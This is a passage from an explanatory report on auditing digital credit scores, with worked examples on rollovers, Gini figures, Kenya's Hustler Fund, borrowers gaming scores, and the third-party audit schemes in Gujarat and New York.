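| Brian, one loan and two rollovers | KSh 450 | KSh 1,000 | One, extended twice |
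| Mercy, who borrows again at once | KSh 450 | KSh 1,000 | Three, all repaid on time |

Each time, Mercy repays KSh 1,150 and borrows KSh 1,000 again, so she pays KSh 150 to stay in debt, just like Brian. She differs from Njeri in that she borrows again on the day she repays, whereas Njeri waits about a month. The regulator can calculate the share of a lender's loans issued within a day or two of the borrower's last repayment.

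Quick re-borrowing is common among people who are doing well. A market trader might borrow every morning to buy stock and repay from the day's sales. In Tanzania, people who borrowed early in the morning were the most likely to repay on time, and CGAP suspects that many were such traders. People who borrowed at 1 or 2 a.m. were the most likely to default.

Kenyan data support the same conclusion. Among Provider F's customers with accounts at several lenders, 25.5% of those who borrowed again within 30 days both from the same lender and from another had defaulted at some point, compared with 36.2% of all its borrowers. Part of that difference arises because a lender that shuts out defaulters will have returning customers with good records. So the lower default rate, like the fact that Mercy has never defaulted, doesn't show that quick re-borrowing is harmless.

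It would also help to know the hour of each loan, the size of successive loans and the movements on the borrower's account. A trader's account receives money from sales before the repayment goes out, while Mercy's empties when she repays and fills up again only when the new loan arrives. Whether her loans shrink over time shows whether she is getting out of debt.

One lender's records can't show how many lenders a customer borrows from, so a regulator has to match customers across lenders. Kenya's competition authority did this by turning each phone number into a scrambled code that was the same in every lender's file. The researchers worked with the codes and were not given names.

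Among the four lenders whose files could be matched, 6% of borrowers had accounts with more than one lender. The true figure is certainly higher, because those files didn't include the two largest products. At one fintech company, 65% of customers had also borrowed elsewhere. In a phone survey for the same inquiry, 33% of mobile loan users reported having several loans at once before the pandemic.

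Most of them gave ordinary reasons, with 52% mentioning an emergency and 35% saying that their limits were too small. A borrower with little credit history whose first limit is KSh 1,000 may need two lenders to buy one sack of stock. Only 7% said they had taken a loan to repay another mobile loan, although people may be reluctant to admit it. Few seem to have been shopping for a better price, since only 12% of mobile loan users said that price had affected their choice of lender.

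Payment records can show which explanation is right. If money from one lender arrives on Tuesday and goes to another lender by Wednesday, the borrower is refinancing. If it goes to a wholesaler, she probably isn't. The mobile-money company has these records, so a regulator without authority over it would have to ask borrowers for their statements. Provider F's customers who borrowed from other lenders but didn't quickly return to Provider F had the highest default rate in the group, at 39.6%. The regulator could start with customers like these.

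**Growth of limits against income.** A lender can keep a customer in debt by raising her limit faster than her earnings. Suppose Achieng earns KSh 10,000 a month and Tausi raises her limit from KSh 3,000 to KSh 9,000 in a year. With a fee of 15%, a full loan would cost KSh 10,350 to repay after 30 days, more than she earns in that time. She could repay only by using savings, asking relatives or borrowing again. The regulator can calculate the ratio for every customer:

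repayment burden = amount due within 30 days ÷ income over the same 30 days

Achieng's burden has risen from 35% to 104%. For comparison, people in the Nigerian trial who went through the usual approval process borrowed an average of about 10% of their monthly income in a month.

A limit may rise only because the lender started low, knowing nothing about the customer. The Nigerian lender gradually offers larger loans to people who repay, and a customer with a growing business will want them. The more important question is how the lender changes the limit when a customer has trouble repaying. At Provider F, each extra shilling of penalties a customer had built up was associated with a next loan KSh 1.16 smaller, which is what a careful lender would do. A lender that raised limits after a rollover would be harder to defend.

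The audit's weak point is its measure of income. If Tausi's parser counts loans from other apps as earnings, Achieng's income will appear to rise as she borrows more. The regulator should ask the lender to recalculate income without loans and family transfers, then check a sample against customers' own mobile-money statements. The lender should also report whether the customer asked for each increase.

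### From warning signs to evidence of harm

The four signs are more reliable together. A trader may have a good reason to borrow every day, and another customer may have a good reason to use three lenders, but someone who repeatedly pays late, re-borrows the same day and owes more than she earns is unlikely to have an innocent explanation for all three. The regulator can flag such customers in the loan records and have someone phone them.

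Kenya's inquiry asked suitable questions about what people had given up to repay. Most mobile loan users said they had cut spending on food and other things, and almost half had left another debt unpaid. The survey took place during the pandemic, so these figures can't serve as a baseline, but a regulator doesn't need one if it phones flagged and unflagged customers of the same lender in the same week. If half of the flagged group and 30% of the others had cut back on food, about 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

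Flagged customers may have been poorer to begin with, so a gap would show that the signs identify people in difficulty, but not that the loans caused it. To find out, Tausi could pick half of its flagged customers at random, make them wait a week between loans, and lend to the rest as before. If those who waited went without food less often and defaulted less, instant re-lending was doing harm. If they went hungry more often or turned to more expensive lenders, the loans were helping. The regulator would have to insist that the trial measure what happens to borrowers as well as what Tausi earns.

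## Can a credit score meet its target and still fail?

Loan records can reveal borrowers in trouble, but a lender's board and investors usually see other figures, such as the Gini coefficient, the repayment rate and the number of customers. These can look good while the loans go badly. Sometimes the lender has picked a poor target. The developers of a child-welfare model that Eticas audited made this mistake when they chose an outcome that was easy to predict. Sometimes a lender with a sensible target improves the reported number without improving its loans. Borrowers can also learn what raises their scores and change their behaviour until the score no longer separates good payers from bad ones.

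An auditor should find out which of these has happened, because the remedies differ. If the target was poorly chosen, the model needs a new label. If the reported figure makes the model look better than it is, the figure needs an independent count. If borrowers have learned to influence the score, the lender needs a different model.

### Nine months among Nairobi's credit scorers

Mwesigwa and colleagues encountered all of these problems. Between February and November 2025, the lead author lived in Nairobi and followed four startups that build credit scores. He attended 11 technology events and held 32 interviews with 30 people, 13 of whom worked in AI and data and eight in financial services. The startups gave him only partial access, and many of the people he met guarded company secrets. So the study is good evidence of how credit scorers work and what worries them, but weaker evidence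 of how well scores perform across the market.

The largest startup, which the researchers call Moonshot, had between 10 and 20 staff. When it launched a new score, its chief technology officer told guests at the launch that it was 80% better than rival scores at separating good borrowers from bad, but he didn't name the rivals. That could mean, for example, a Gini of 0.45 against 0.25, but the guests had no way to check.

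Moonshot's first model relied on little more than how much money passed through a person's accounts in six months. The team assumed that someone who moved KSh 1.5 million would certainly repay a KSh 500 loan, but only about 20% of borrowers repaid. The model measured whether people could repay, but repayment depended more on whether they were willing to. The team learned that people with plenty of money didn't mind the small penalties, and that borrowers with five or six lenders chose whom to pay first.

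Moonshot later stopped sorting applicants into accepted and refused, and now gives each person a credit limit that rises if they behave well. Starting limits in Kenya can be as low as $0.80. Small limits reduce the lender's losses, but they also make approval rates useless as a test of fairness. If Tausi Credit offered every applicant at least KSh 100, it would approve everyone and have a perfect disparate-impact ratio of 1, even if most men could borrow KSh 3,000 and most women only KSh 100. An auditor of such a lender has to compare limits instead.

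The startups also look for signs of fraud, and some of these are easy to defend. Moonshot treats it as suspicious if someone uses one phone to make 20 loan applications in ten days under four different numbers. But it also gives each phone an identifier to see whether other people borrow on it. Many rural and poorer urban Kenyans share phones, and Mwesigwa and colleagues argue that the startups treat this ordinary custom as a risk. The researchers don't report how many applicants lost money or a loan because of it. An auditor could check whether borrowers who shared a phone and still got a loan defaulted more often than others.

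Reused phone numbers cause a related problem. An engineering manager at a large telephone company told the researchers that a single number may have had six or seven owners. Someone who buys a recycled SIM card can inherit the previous owner's unpaid loan, and even a listing at a credit bureau.

### Does a high Gini mean few defaults?

A product lead at a Kenyan bank complained to Mwesigwa and colleagues about scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85. When the bank used these scores to lend, 15% to 30% of the loans defaulted. The researchers infer from the formula that such a Gini should typically produce default rates of 3% to 6%, and that the real Gini was probably 0.25 at most.

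A credit score can meet its Gini target and still leave the lender with a high default rate, because the Gini measures only how well the score ranks people. The default rate also depends on the share of applicants who default and the share the lender approves.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to Tausi, and its score sorts them into five equal bands from safest to riskiest.

| Band | Defaulters | Repayers | Default rate if Tausi approves this band and all safer ones |
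|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 4 | 196 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 16 | 184 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 60 | 140 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 140 | 60 | 27.5% |
| 5 (riskiest) | 180 | 20 | 40.0% |

There are 400 defaulters and 600 repayers, which makes 240,000 possible pairs. In 203,136 of them the repayer is in a safer band. In another 24,128 both people are in the same band, and each of these pairs counts as half. This gives:

AUC = (203,136 + 12,064) ÷ 240,000 = 0.897

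Gini = 2 × 0.897 − 1 = 0.79

If Tausi approves two bands, 5% of its loans default, which is within the range Mwesigwa and colleagues expected. If it approves four, 27.5% default, which is close to the worst the product lead saw. The score and its Gini are the same in both cases.

The default rate also depends on who applies. If each band had a quarter as many defaulters and the same number of repayers, the Gini would still be 0.79, but approving four bands would lead to a default rate of only 8.7%.

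A better reason to distrust the product lead's scorecards is that a Gini of 0.80 or more is unusually high. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told the researchers that a good behavioural model has a Gini of 0.6 and a decent application model at least 0.3. A figure so far above these may mean that the developers tested the model on the same loans they used to train it. They may also have used information the lender learns only after making the loan, such as whether the borrower was charged a late fee.

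Lenders can also accept a high default rate on purpose. The same product lead expected 20% to 30% of new customers in Kenya's mass market to default, whatever the scorecard. The rest tend to come back, and their fees cover the losses. Take the third band, where 30% default. On a first loan of KSh 3,000 with a fee of KSh 450, Tausi expects to lose:

0.3 × 3,000 + 150 − 0.7 × 450 = KSh 735

If 2% of returning customers default, Tausi earns about KSh 231 on each further loan. It recovers its loss once the customers who repaid have each borrowed about five more times. Tausi's default rate would then be part of its business plan, and its score would be working as the company intended. Reliable customers would pay for the plan through their fees, and the defaulters could be listed at a credit bureau.

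### The Hustler Fund and its default rates

The Kenyan government launched a digital lender, the Hustler Fund, on 30 November 2022. It lends between KSh 500 and KSh 50,000 for 14 days at 8% a year. The engineering manager told Mwesigwa and colleagues that existing scores shut out most of the population, and that the designers therefore left out two common signals, sports betting and the amount of money passing through an account. Kenya's president announced that the fund would not report defaulters to credit bureaus.

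If the target was to reach people, Kenya's Hustler Fund met it. By September 2024, 23.3 million customers had signed up and the fund had lent individuals KSh 52.9 billion. But *Failing the Hustlers* (2025), a study by the Kenya Human Rights Commission, a civil rights group, found no measurable effect on businesses or jobs. The commission considered a first loan of KSh 500, repayable in 14 days, too small and too short-term for starting or building a business. It put the default rate at 68.3% and called for the government to scrap the fund.

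That figure needs care because KHRC dates it to December 2022, when the first loans had only just fallen due. Daily repayment rates between 14 and 20 December ranged from 32% to 59%, so the figure is close to the default rate that the worst of those days would imply. Mwesigwa and colleagues repeat it as the highest default rate in the country. KHRC also reports later, different figures from Kenya's Auditor General.

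| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Default rate in December 2022, according to KHRC | 68.3% |
| Share of the money lent by June 2023 that borrowers had not repaid | 34.2% |
| Share of the money lent by June 2023 that was more than 90 days late | 25.7% |
| Loans more than 90 days late in June 2023, as a share of all customers by September 2024 | 61% |

The second row is KSh 10.95 billion divided by KSh 32.0 billion. KHRC prints the result as 32.4%, and Citizen Digital's *KHRC wants 'failed' Hustler Fund scrapped, warns of attempts to reform it* gives 32%. The last row assumes that each of the 14.2 million late loans belonged to a different person, which is plausible because the fund freezes a defaulter's account. The Auditor General declined to give an opinion on the fund's accounts because documents were missing, so all the June figures are uncertain.

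The measures differ so much because some count customers and others count money. The average late loan was only KSh 579, so most defaulters had probably taken a first small loan and never returned. People who repaid could borrow repeatedly, which increased the total lent. Most customers may therefore have defaulted even though the fund got back about two thirds of its money. The engineering manager's estimate that "well below 40%" of loans were repaid fits the share of customers who repaid better than the share of money repaid. KHRC's claim that KSh 340 of every KSh 500 is lost relies on the December figure, and the June data support a loss of about half that size.

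It is unclear how much of this came from ignoring betting. The designers also removed the threat of a credit bureau listing, and being late cost almost nothing, since a month's delay on KSh 500 added about KSh 4 in interest. A borrower who owed several lenders therefore had good reason to pay the Hustler Fund last. The engineering manager said the companies involved saw the fund "as a political promise, not as a business decision". Moonshot accounted for betting with another feature, which it kept secret. The fund could test the effect of ignoring betting by rescoring past borrowers with their betting records included and checking whether the new scores predicted repayment better.

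The official in charge of the fund described it as a remedy for the failures of the credit market. She stressed that five million of the 26 million borrowers had repaid "really well". A lender whose target is the number of people reached can count itself successful at almost any default rate. According to Citizen Digital, the Treasury nevertheless cut the fund's yearly allocation from KSh 10 billion to KSh 5 billion and then, for 2025/26, to KSh 300 million.

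### Better numbers without better loans

A lender can lower its reported default rate by growing quickly. Suppose Tausi makes 10,000 loans in January, 20,000 in February and 40,000 in March, and one in five of each month's loans defaults. At the end of March, almost none of the March loans have fallen due. Tausi has 6,000 overdue loans out of 70,000 and reports a rate of 8.6%, although the true rate is 20%. An investor would see the problem only when growth slowed. This can happen without anyone lying, and a manager whose bonus depends on the default rate would have a reason to keep expanding lending.

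The Gini can also mislead, because it depends on which borrowers the lender includes in the test. In the five-band example, if Tausi cautiously approved two bands and measured its Gini on those 400 borrowers, it would get 0.32, because it had already rejected the applicants who were easiest to identify as likely defaulters. If it recklessly approved four bands, it would get 0.71 from the same score. An investor who compared only the Ginis would prefer the lender with a 27.5% default rate to the one with 5%.

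Tausi could also add 100 obvious fraudsters to the test, people it would never lend to. If the score ranked them all at the bottom, the Gini for all applicants would rise from 0.79 to 0.83, but Tausi would make the same loans. An auditor should therefore ask which people a Gini covers and insist on the same group for every lender.

### When borrowers learn the rules

Borrowers have good reasons to work out how a score works. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that customers had realised they could raise their limits by using their accounts more. His bank responded by basing 85% of the final score on credit bureau records and 15% on its own data. Economists call the underlying problem Goodhart's Law, after Charles Goodhart, who noted in 1975 that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

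Some of the changes people make to raise their credit scores are good for them. An early version of *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which a larger loan limit was among the five most common reasons for saving in a digital account. Saving more to get a larger loan also makes a person a safer borrower, unlike sending 50 empty texts to look busy.

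The full study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), tested in Kenya whether a score can allow for such behaviour in advance. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, the researchers built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid people according to what it predicted about them, for instance that they had a high income. The payments were about the size of a typical digital loan. The study had 1,557 participants.

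The researchers first recorded participants' ordinary behaviour in weeks without rewards. To measure how hard each behaviour is to change, they then paid people randomly set amounts for changing one thing at a time, such as KSh 3 for each text they sent. Finally, they offered up to KSh 1,000 to anyone the app classified as a particular type of person, such as a high earner. The app randomly used either a standard scoring rule or a manipulation-resistant one. Some participants saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn, while others had to guess.

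The model of behaviour behind the resistant rule is simple. Changing a behaviour a little costs little, but the cost grows with the square of the change:

gain = weight × change − ½ × cost × change²

A person gains most by choosing:

change = weight ÷ cost

The weight is the reward for each extra action. The cost figures below come from the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). The last column applies the formula to a reward of one US cent per action.

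| Behaviour | Cost figure | Extra actions per week for a one-cent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 1 |
| Making a call that the other person misses | 1.91 | 0.5 |

The 2020 version measured the effect directly and found that a one-cent reward led people to send about 25 more texts, close to the formula's figure of 29. A standard rule gives texts a large weight if they predict well in old data. The resistant rule uses the weights that give the smallest errors after people have reacted, so it relies less on texts and more on things that are hard to change.

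When participants could see the formula, the standard rules performed 23% worse (standard error 5.9 points), and the rules designed to resist manipulation performed 9.3% worse (standard error 4.2). Designing for manipulation therefore removed about 59% of the loss from showing participants the formula, although that estimate has a wide margin of error. The appendix predicts that if the rule stays secret, using a resistant rule raises the typical error for income only from $3.57 to $3.58.

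Lenders often say that they can't explain a score because applicants would exploit it. The experiment partly supports this, since the standard rules got much worse once people knew them. But it also suggests that a lender willing to redesign its score could publish the formula and keep most of the score's accuracy. Lenders have even less reason to withhold the formula from an auditor, who can review it without revealing it to borrowers.

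The experiment is a limited guide to credit. It predicted income and intelligence, not repayment, and it did so poorly. In the 2020 version, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The participants were smartphone owners who could travel to an office in Nairobi. They had one week to react to each rule, while real borrowers have years to share tricks.

The method also requires paying people to change their behaviour, which a small lender may not be able to afford. The researchers also tested a cheaper option, a survey asking people how much they would change. For income, a rule built on the survey answers would have avoided about four fifths of the extra error that the full method avoided, but for intelligence it would have done no better than the standard rule.

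Most lenders simply retrain their models. One large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that it updates its behavioural models every month. Retraining helps if borrowers change slowly, but it can also leave the model and borrowers repeatedly reacting to each other. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how retraining can fail, a model trained only on the latest data kept alternating between high and low weights on an easily faked feature. A model trained on all past data needed more than a thousand rounds to settle.

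### Who pays for a tougher score

A lender that fears manipulation can raise its cut-off, so that people who have inflated their records still fall short. Honest applicants then face the higher bar too. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with what they call the social burden:

social burden = average cost that a creditworthy applicant must pay to be approved

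Suppose Tausi approves people with at least 20 mobile-money transactions a month, and anyone can fake an extra one for KSh 10 by sending money to a friend and back. Five creditworthy applicants have 16, 18, 24, 28 and 35 real transactions. To be approved, the first would have to spend KSh 40 and the second KSh 20, an average of KSh 12 across the five. If Tausi notices the fakes and raises the minimum to 30, the five would have to spend KSh 140, 120, 60, 20 and 0. The average would rise to KSh 68, and the applicants with the fewest real transactions would pay the most.

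Milli and colleagues prove this more generally. Under their assumptions about costs, a lender can exceed the accuracy of its ordinary cut-off only by raising the burden on creditworthy applicants. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, and that the gap widens as the lender's accuracy improves. A group can be disadvantaged because its records look worse to begin with or because improving them costs its members more. A woman who shares a phone with her husband might face both problems.

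The proof assumes that everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly, which the researchers think is unlikely in practice. Applicants who don't know the rule won't pay for fake transactions, but Tausi will refuse them, which may harm them more. The Kenyan experiment suggests that people differ a lot in their ability to respond. In the 2020 version, the person at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as the person at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of about 10%, so most of the difference came from things the researchers hadn't measured.

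The Kenyan bank now bases 85% of its score on bureau records, which customers can't easily fake but thin-file borrowers hardly have. The change may well reduce the bank's losses while hurting the people that alternative data were supposed to help.

Lenders have some choice about how much of this burden to impose. Milli and colleagues recommend a cut-off between the ordinary one and the one that is best for the lender. Björkegren and colleagues show how to add the burden on applicants to the quantity that the model minimises, and point out that a company interested only in profit may leave it out. A regulator could ask for approval rates among creditworthy thin-file borrowers before and after each anti-fraud change, which would at least show whether these borrowers were being refused more often.

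### Putting the borrower's welfare into the score

If repayment and profit are poor targets, a lender could train a second model to predict how a loan will affect the borrower. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, describe how to combine the two predictions. The lender approves an applicant if:

(1 − α) × expected profit + α × expected change in welfare ≥ 0

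The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the lender gives to the borrower's welfare relative to profit. At 0 the lender considers only profit, and at 1 only welfare. This invented example measures both in shillings, so a welfare gain of KSh 200 makes the borrower as much better off as receiving KSh 200 would.

| Applicant | Expected profit | Expected change in welfare | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
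|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieng, a reliable trader | 60 | +200 | Approve (60) | Approve (88) | Approve (130) |
| Brian, who pays for repeated extensions | 300 | −500 | Approve (300) | Approve (140) | Refuse (−100) |
| Wanjiru, a risky borrower with school fees to pay | −50 | +400 | Refuse (−50) | Approve (40) | Approve (175) |

Tausi starts lending to Wanjiru once α passes about 0.11, but it keeps lending to Brian until α passes 0.375, because he is so profitable. Rolf and colleagues prove that trading profit for welfare has diminishing returns, so the first shillings a lender gives up add the most welfare. In their test on about 40,000 YouTube videos, they could raise average quality substantially with almost no loss of viewer engagement. They also tested the method on fishery data, but not on loans.

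The formula is easy to run, but predicting welfare is much harder than predicting repayment. Lenders train repayment models on hundreds of thousands of loans, while welfare data would have to come from comparisons like the Nigerian trial, which surveyed only 1,618 people. The existing studies also found different benefits, and how to combine mood, food and debt into the single number a model is trained to predict is a moral judgement that data can't settle.

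Rolf and colleagues show how bad predictions limit the method. The most that a lender can lose, compared with perfect knowledge, is:

(1 − α) × average error in profit + α × average error in welfare

If Tausi's profit predictions are off by KSh 50 on average and its welfare predictions by KSh 300, the most it can lose per applicant is KSh 100 when the weight on welfare is α = 0.2 and KSh 175 when α = 0.5. A lender's decisions can get worse as it gives more weight to an outcome it predicts poorly.

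Adding up everyone's welfare allows small gains for many borrowers to outweigh ruin for a few. A welfare score is also a target that people can game. If customers learned that cheerful survey answers led to bigger loans, they would give them, and a lender that designed the survey could choose questions that made its loans look good. For a regulator with few staff, welfare measures are probably more useful for checking a lender's results than for making lending decisions. A simpler step is to train the model on a better label, such as "repaid on time and did not borrow again within a week".

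### What an auditor can check

The auditor should first ask for the label's written definition and the code that produces it. The auditor should check the rules on lateness and rollovers and look for loans the definition leaves out, such as those the lender has written off or blamed on fraud. The auditor can then calculate the label by hand for a few hundred loans and compare the results with the lender's. If they differ, the model is learning something other than the written definition.

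Next, the auditor should compare the predicted and actual default rates for each month's loans. This exposes a lender hiding defaults behind growth or a score that has stopped working. The Gini would not reliably reveal either problem. Suppose Tausi makes 5,000 loans a month, predicts that 8% will default, and counts defaults 60 days after each loan.

| Month of lending | Predicted default | Actual default |
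|---|---|---|
| January | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| February | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| March | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| April | 8.0% | 14.2% |

With 5,000 loans, chance would rarely move the actual default rate by more than about 0.8 percentage points, so something had changed by March. The auditor can look for the cause in the features. If borrowers have learned to send extra texts, the average number of texts will have jumped, and the people who send the most will be defaulting more than before. A drought would raise defaults among farmers and food sellers however many texts they sent. If the lender had always approved risky applicants on purpose, the predicted default rate would be high and the actual rate would match it.

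The auditor should also count refinanced loans as unpaid. Suppose 1,000 Tausi loans fall due in April. Customers repay 850 and don't borrow again that week, 50 go unpaid, and the other 100 are rolled over or followed by a new Tausi loan within two days. Tausi reports a repayment rate of 95%, but counting the refinanced loans as unpaid gives 85%. Some of those 100 customers will be traders who borrow every day and do well, so the auditor should follow each chain of loans until the customer either spends a month without debt to Tausi or defaults. If 40 of the 100 chains end in default, 9% of the April borrowers failed to repay in the end, against the 5% that Tausi reported.

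Finally, the auditor can ask Tausi to retrain its model with refinanced loans marked as unpaid and list the customers who would get a different decision. If the new model would refuse many of Tausi's most profitable customers, the old label rewarded the company for keeping people in debt. The auditor should phone a sample of those customers before recommending that Tausi switch, because the stricter label could also cut off the traders.

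## Can a weak regulator trust an auditor?

If an auditor counts Tausi Credit's refinanced loans as unpaid, the company's repayment rate falls from 95% to 85%, and the company has a good reason to hire somebody else next year. In most audit markets, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor and receives the report. A central bank with no data scientists may get a copy, but it can't tell whether the auditor did the work. A careless report costs less to produce and pleases the client more, so careful auditors can lose business to careless ones.

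### Factory audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether better incentives would make auditors more honest. They worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India, which oversees about 20,000 factories. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions three times a year. The rules looked strict, since audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to audit.

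Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and testing the samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new scheme and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old scheme | New scheme |
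|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who repeated the readings | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor matched the repeat readings |

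The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Late in the second year they also visited a sample of plants under the old scheme, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and real pollution in both groups.

Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new scheme cut that share to about 5%.

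Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring better people.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants responded to honest audits because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time, but it did so in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

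Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect. The experiment was too short to show whether the colleges would eventually start colluding with the auditors. The new scheme also didn't increase the share of plants that filed reports, and about 30% of the plants in each group filed none in a typical year.

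Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 adopt part of the design. They assign auditors to projects at random and bar them from auditing firms they have links with, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But the rules leave payment to later guidelines. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* adds that a government official's report prevails over the auditor's when the two conflict, which protects the state against bribed auditors but not bribed officials.

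### Repeating a credit audit

A central bank could copy random assignment and central payment almost unchanged, funded by a levy on licensed lenders, but it would need enough qualified auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while many countries would struggle to find five that can examine a credit model. Neighbouring regulators could share a list of auditors. The flat fee would also have to rise with the size of the lender, or auditors would do too little work on the largest ones.

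Gujarat's repeat readings are harder to copy for credit models, which have no physical emissions to sample. Loans are easier to re-check in one respect, because last year's loan file doesn't change from day to day as pollution does. Two auditors who calculate the approval rate from the same file should get the same answer. But the second team in Gujarat took its own sample, whereas two credit auditors may both rely on a file that the lender prepared. Some of the re-checks therefore have to start with the borrowers instead of the lender's file.

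| What the first auditor reported | How a second auditor could repeat it | How closely the results should agree |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates for women and men | Recalculate them from the stored application file | Exactly |
| The model reproduces past scores | Rerun some of the same applications and some new ones | Exactly, apart from rounding |
| The loan file is complete | Look for payouts from borrowers' mobile-money statements in the file | Every payout should appear |
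| Borrowers cut back on food to repay | Phone some of the same borrowers again | Mostly |
| The lender's control variables are reasonable | Ask for a second opinion | Honest auditors may disagree |

A re-check can be small. If the first auditor misreported 5% of the loans, a second auditor who traced 50 of them at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one error. The regulator also doesn't have to repeat every audit. If it picked 5 of 25 audits at random each year, an auditor who had done five of them would have a 71% chance of having at least one re-checked. Pay for accuracy should reward agreement with the re-check, not the number of faults found, or auditors will start inventing faults.

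A regulator can spot some warning signs without a second auditor. A clerk can check whether an audit cost less than the work should have, as in Gujarat, and can list the disparate-impact ratios that all lenders report. If 20 of 25 ratios fall between 0.80 and 0.85, just above the usual warning line of 0.80, the central bank should re-check those first.

### New York's audit law

New York City requires audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, but it hardly checks them. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers who use such software must pay an independent auditor to compare its results by sex and race every year. They must also publish a summary and tell applicants about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

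For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This is probably the source of Galdon Clavell and Magaard's figure of fewer than 5% of the employers the law covers, but the 391 were the employers sampled, and nobody knows how many the law covers. The law applies only if the software outweighs other factors in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a missing audit is legal.

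A credit regulator that licenses lenders can tell which ones haven't filed a required audit. Kenya's central bank has licensed 252 lenders, so if it required an audit from each, a clerk could check the filings against the list of licensees.

New York also lets employers withhold unfavorable audit results. The law sets no minimum ratio, but publishing a low one could invite a lawsuit. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some thought many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below the 0.8 threshold, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports did. If auditors sent their reports straight to the central bank, lenders couldn't choose which ones it saw.

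*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 people, including auditors. Many of the auditors had audited companies they already worked with, and some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor. One interviewee said that a dishonest auditor could easily choose rows of data "that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no gender records and assumed a 50/50 split because about half the national population is female.

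Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits from 44 reports. Some of the audits tested the software on applicants with randomly generated scores, which provided no information about real applicants. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count because one audit can contain many ratios, and it shows that unfavourable results were sometimes published.

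The larger problem was missing data, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Here is their method with Tausi's figures. The auditor knows the gender of 1,000 men, 600 of whom Tausi approved, and 1,000 women, 540 of whom it approved. The ratio is 0.90. Another 500 applicants have no recorded gender. If all of them were women, the approval rate for women would lie between:

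540 ÷ 1,500 = 36% (if Tausi refused all 500)

1,040 ÷ 1,500 = 69% (if Tausi approved all 500)

The ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.16. By this deliberately extreme test, 70% of the New York ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure would be 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. Either way, a regulator should ask how many applicants an audit left out before interpreting the ratio.

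Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the responsible city agency had enforced the law in its first two years. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never got through to it. The agency found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

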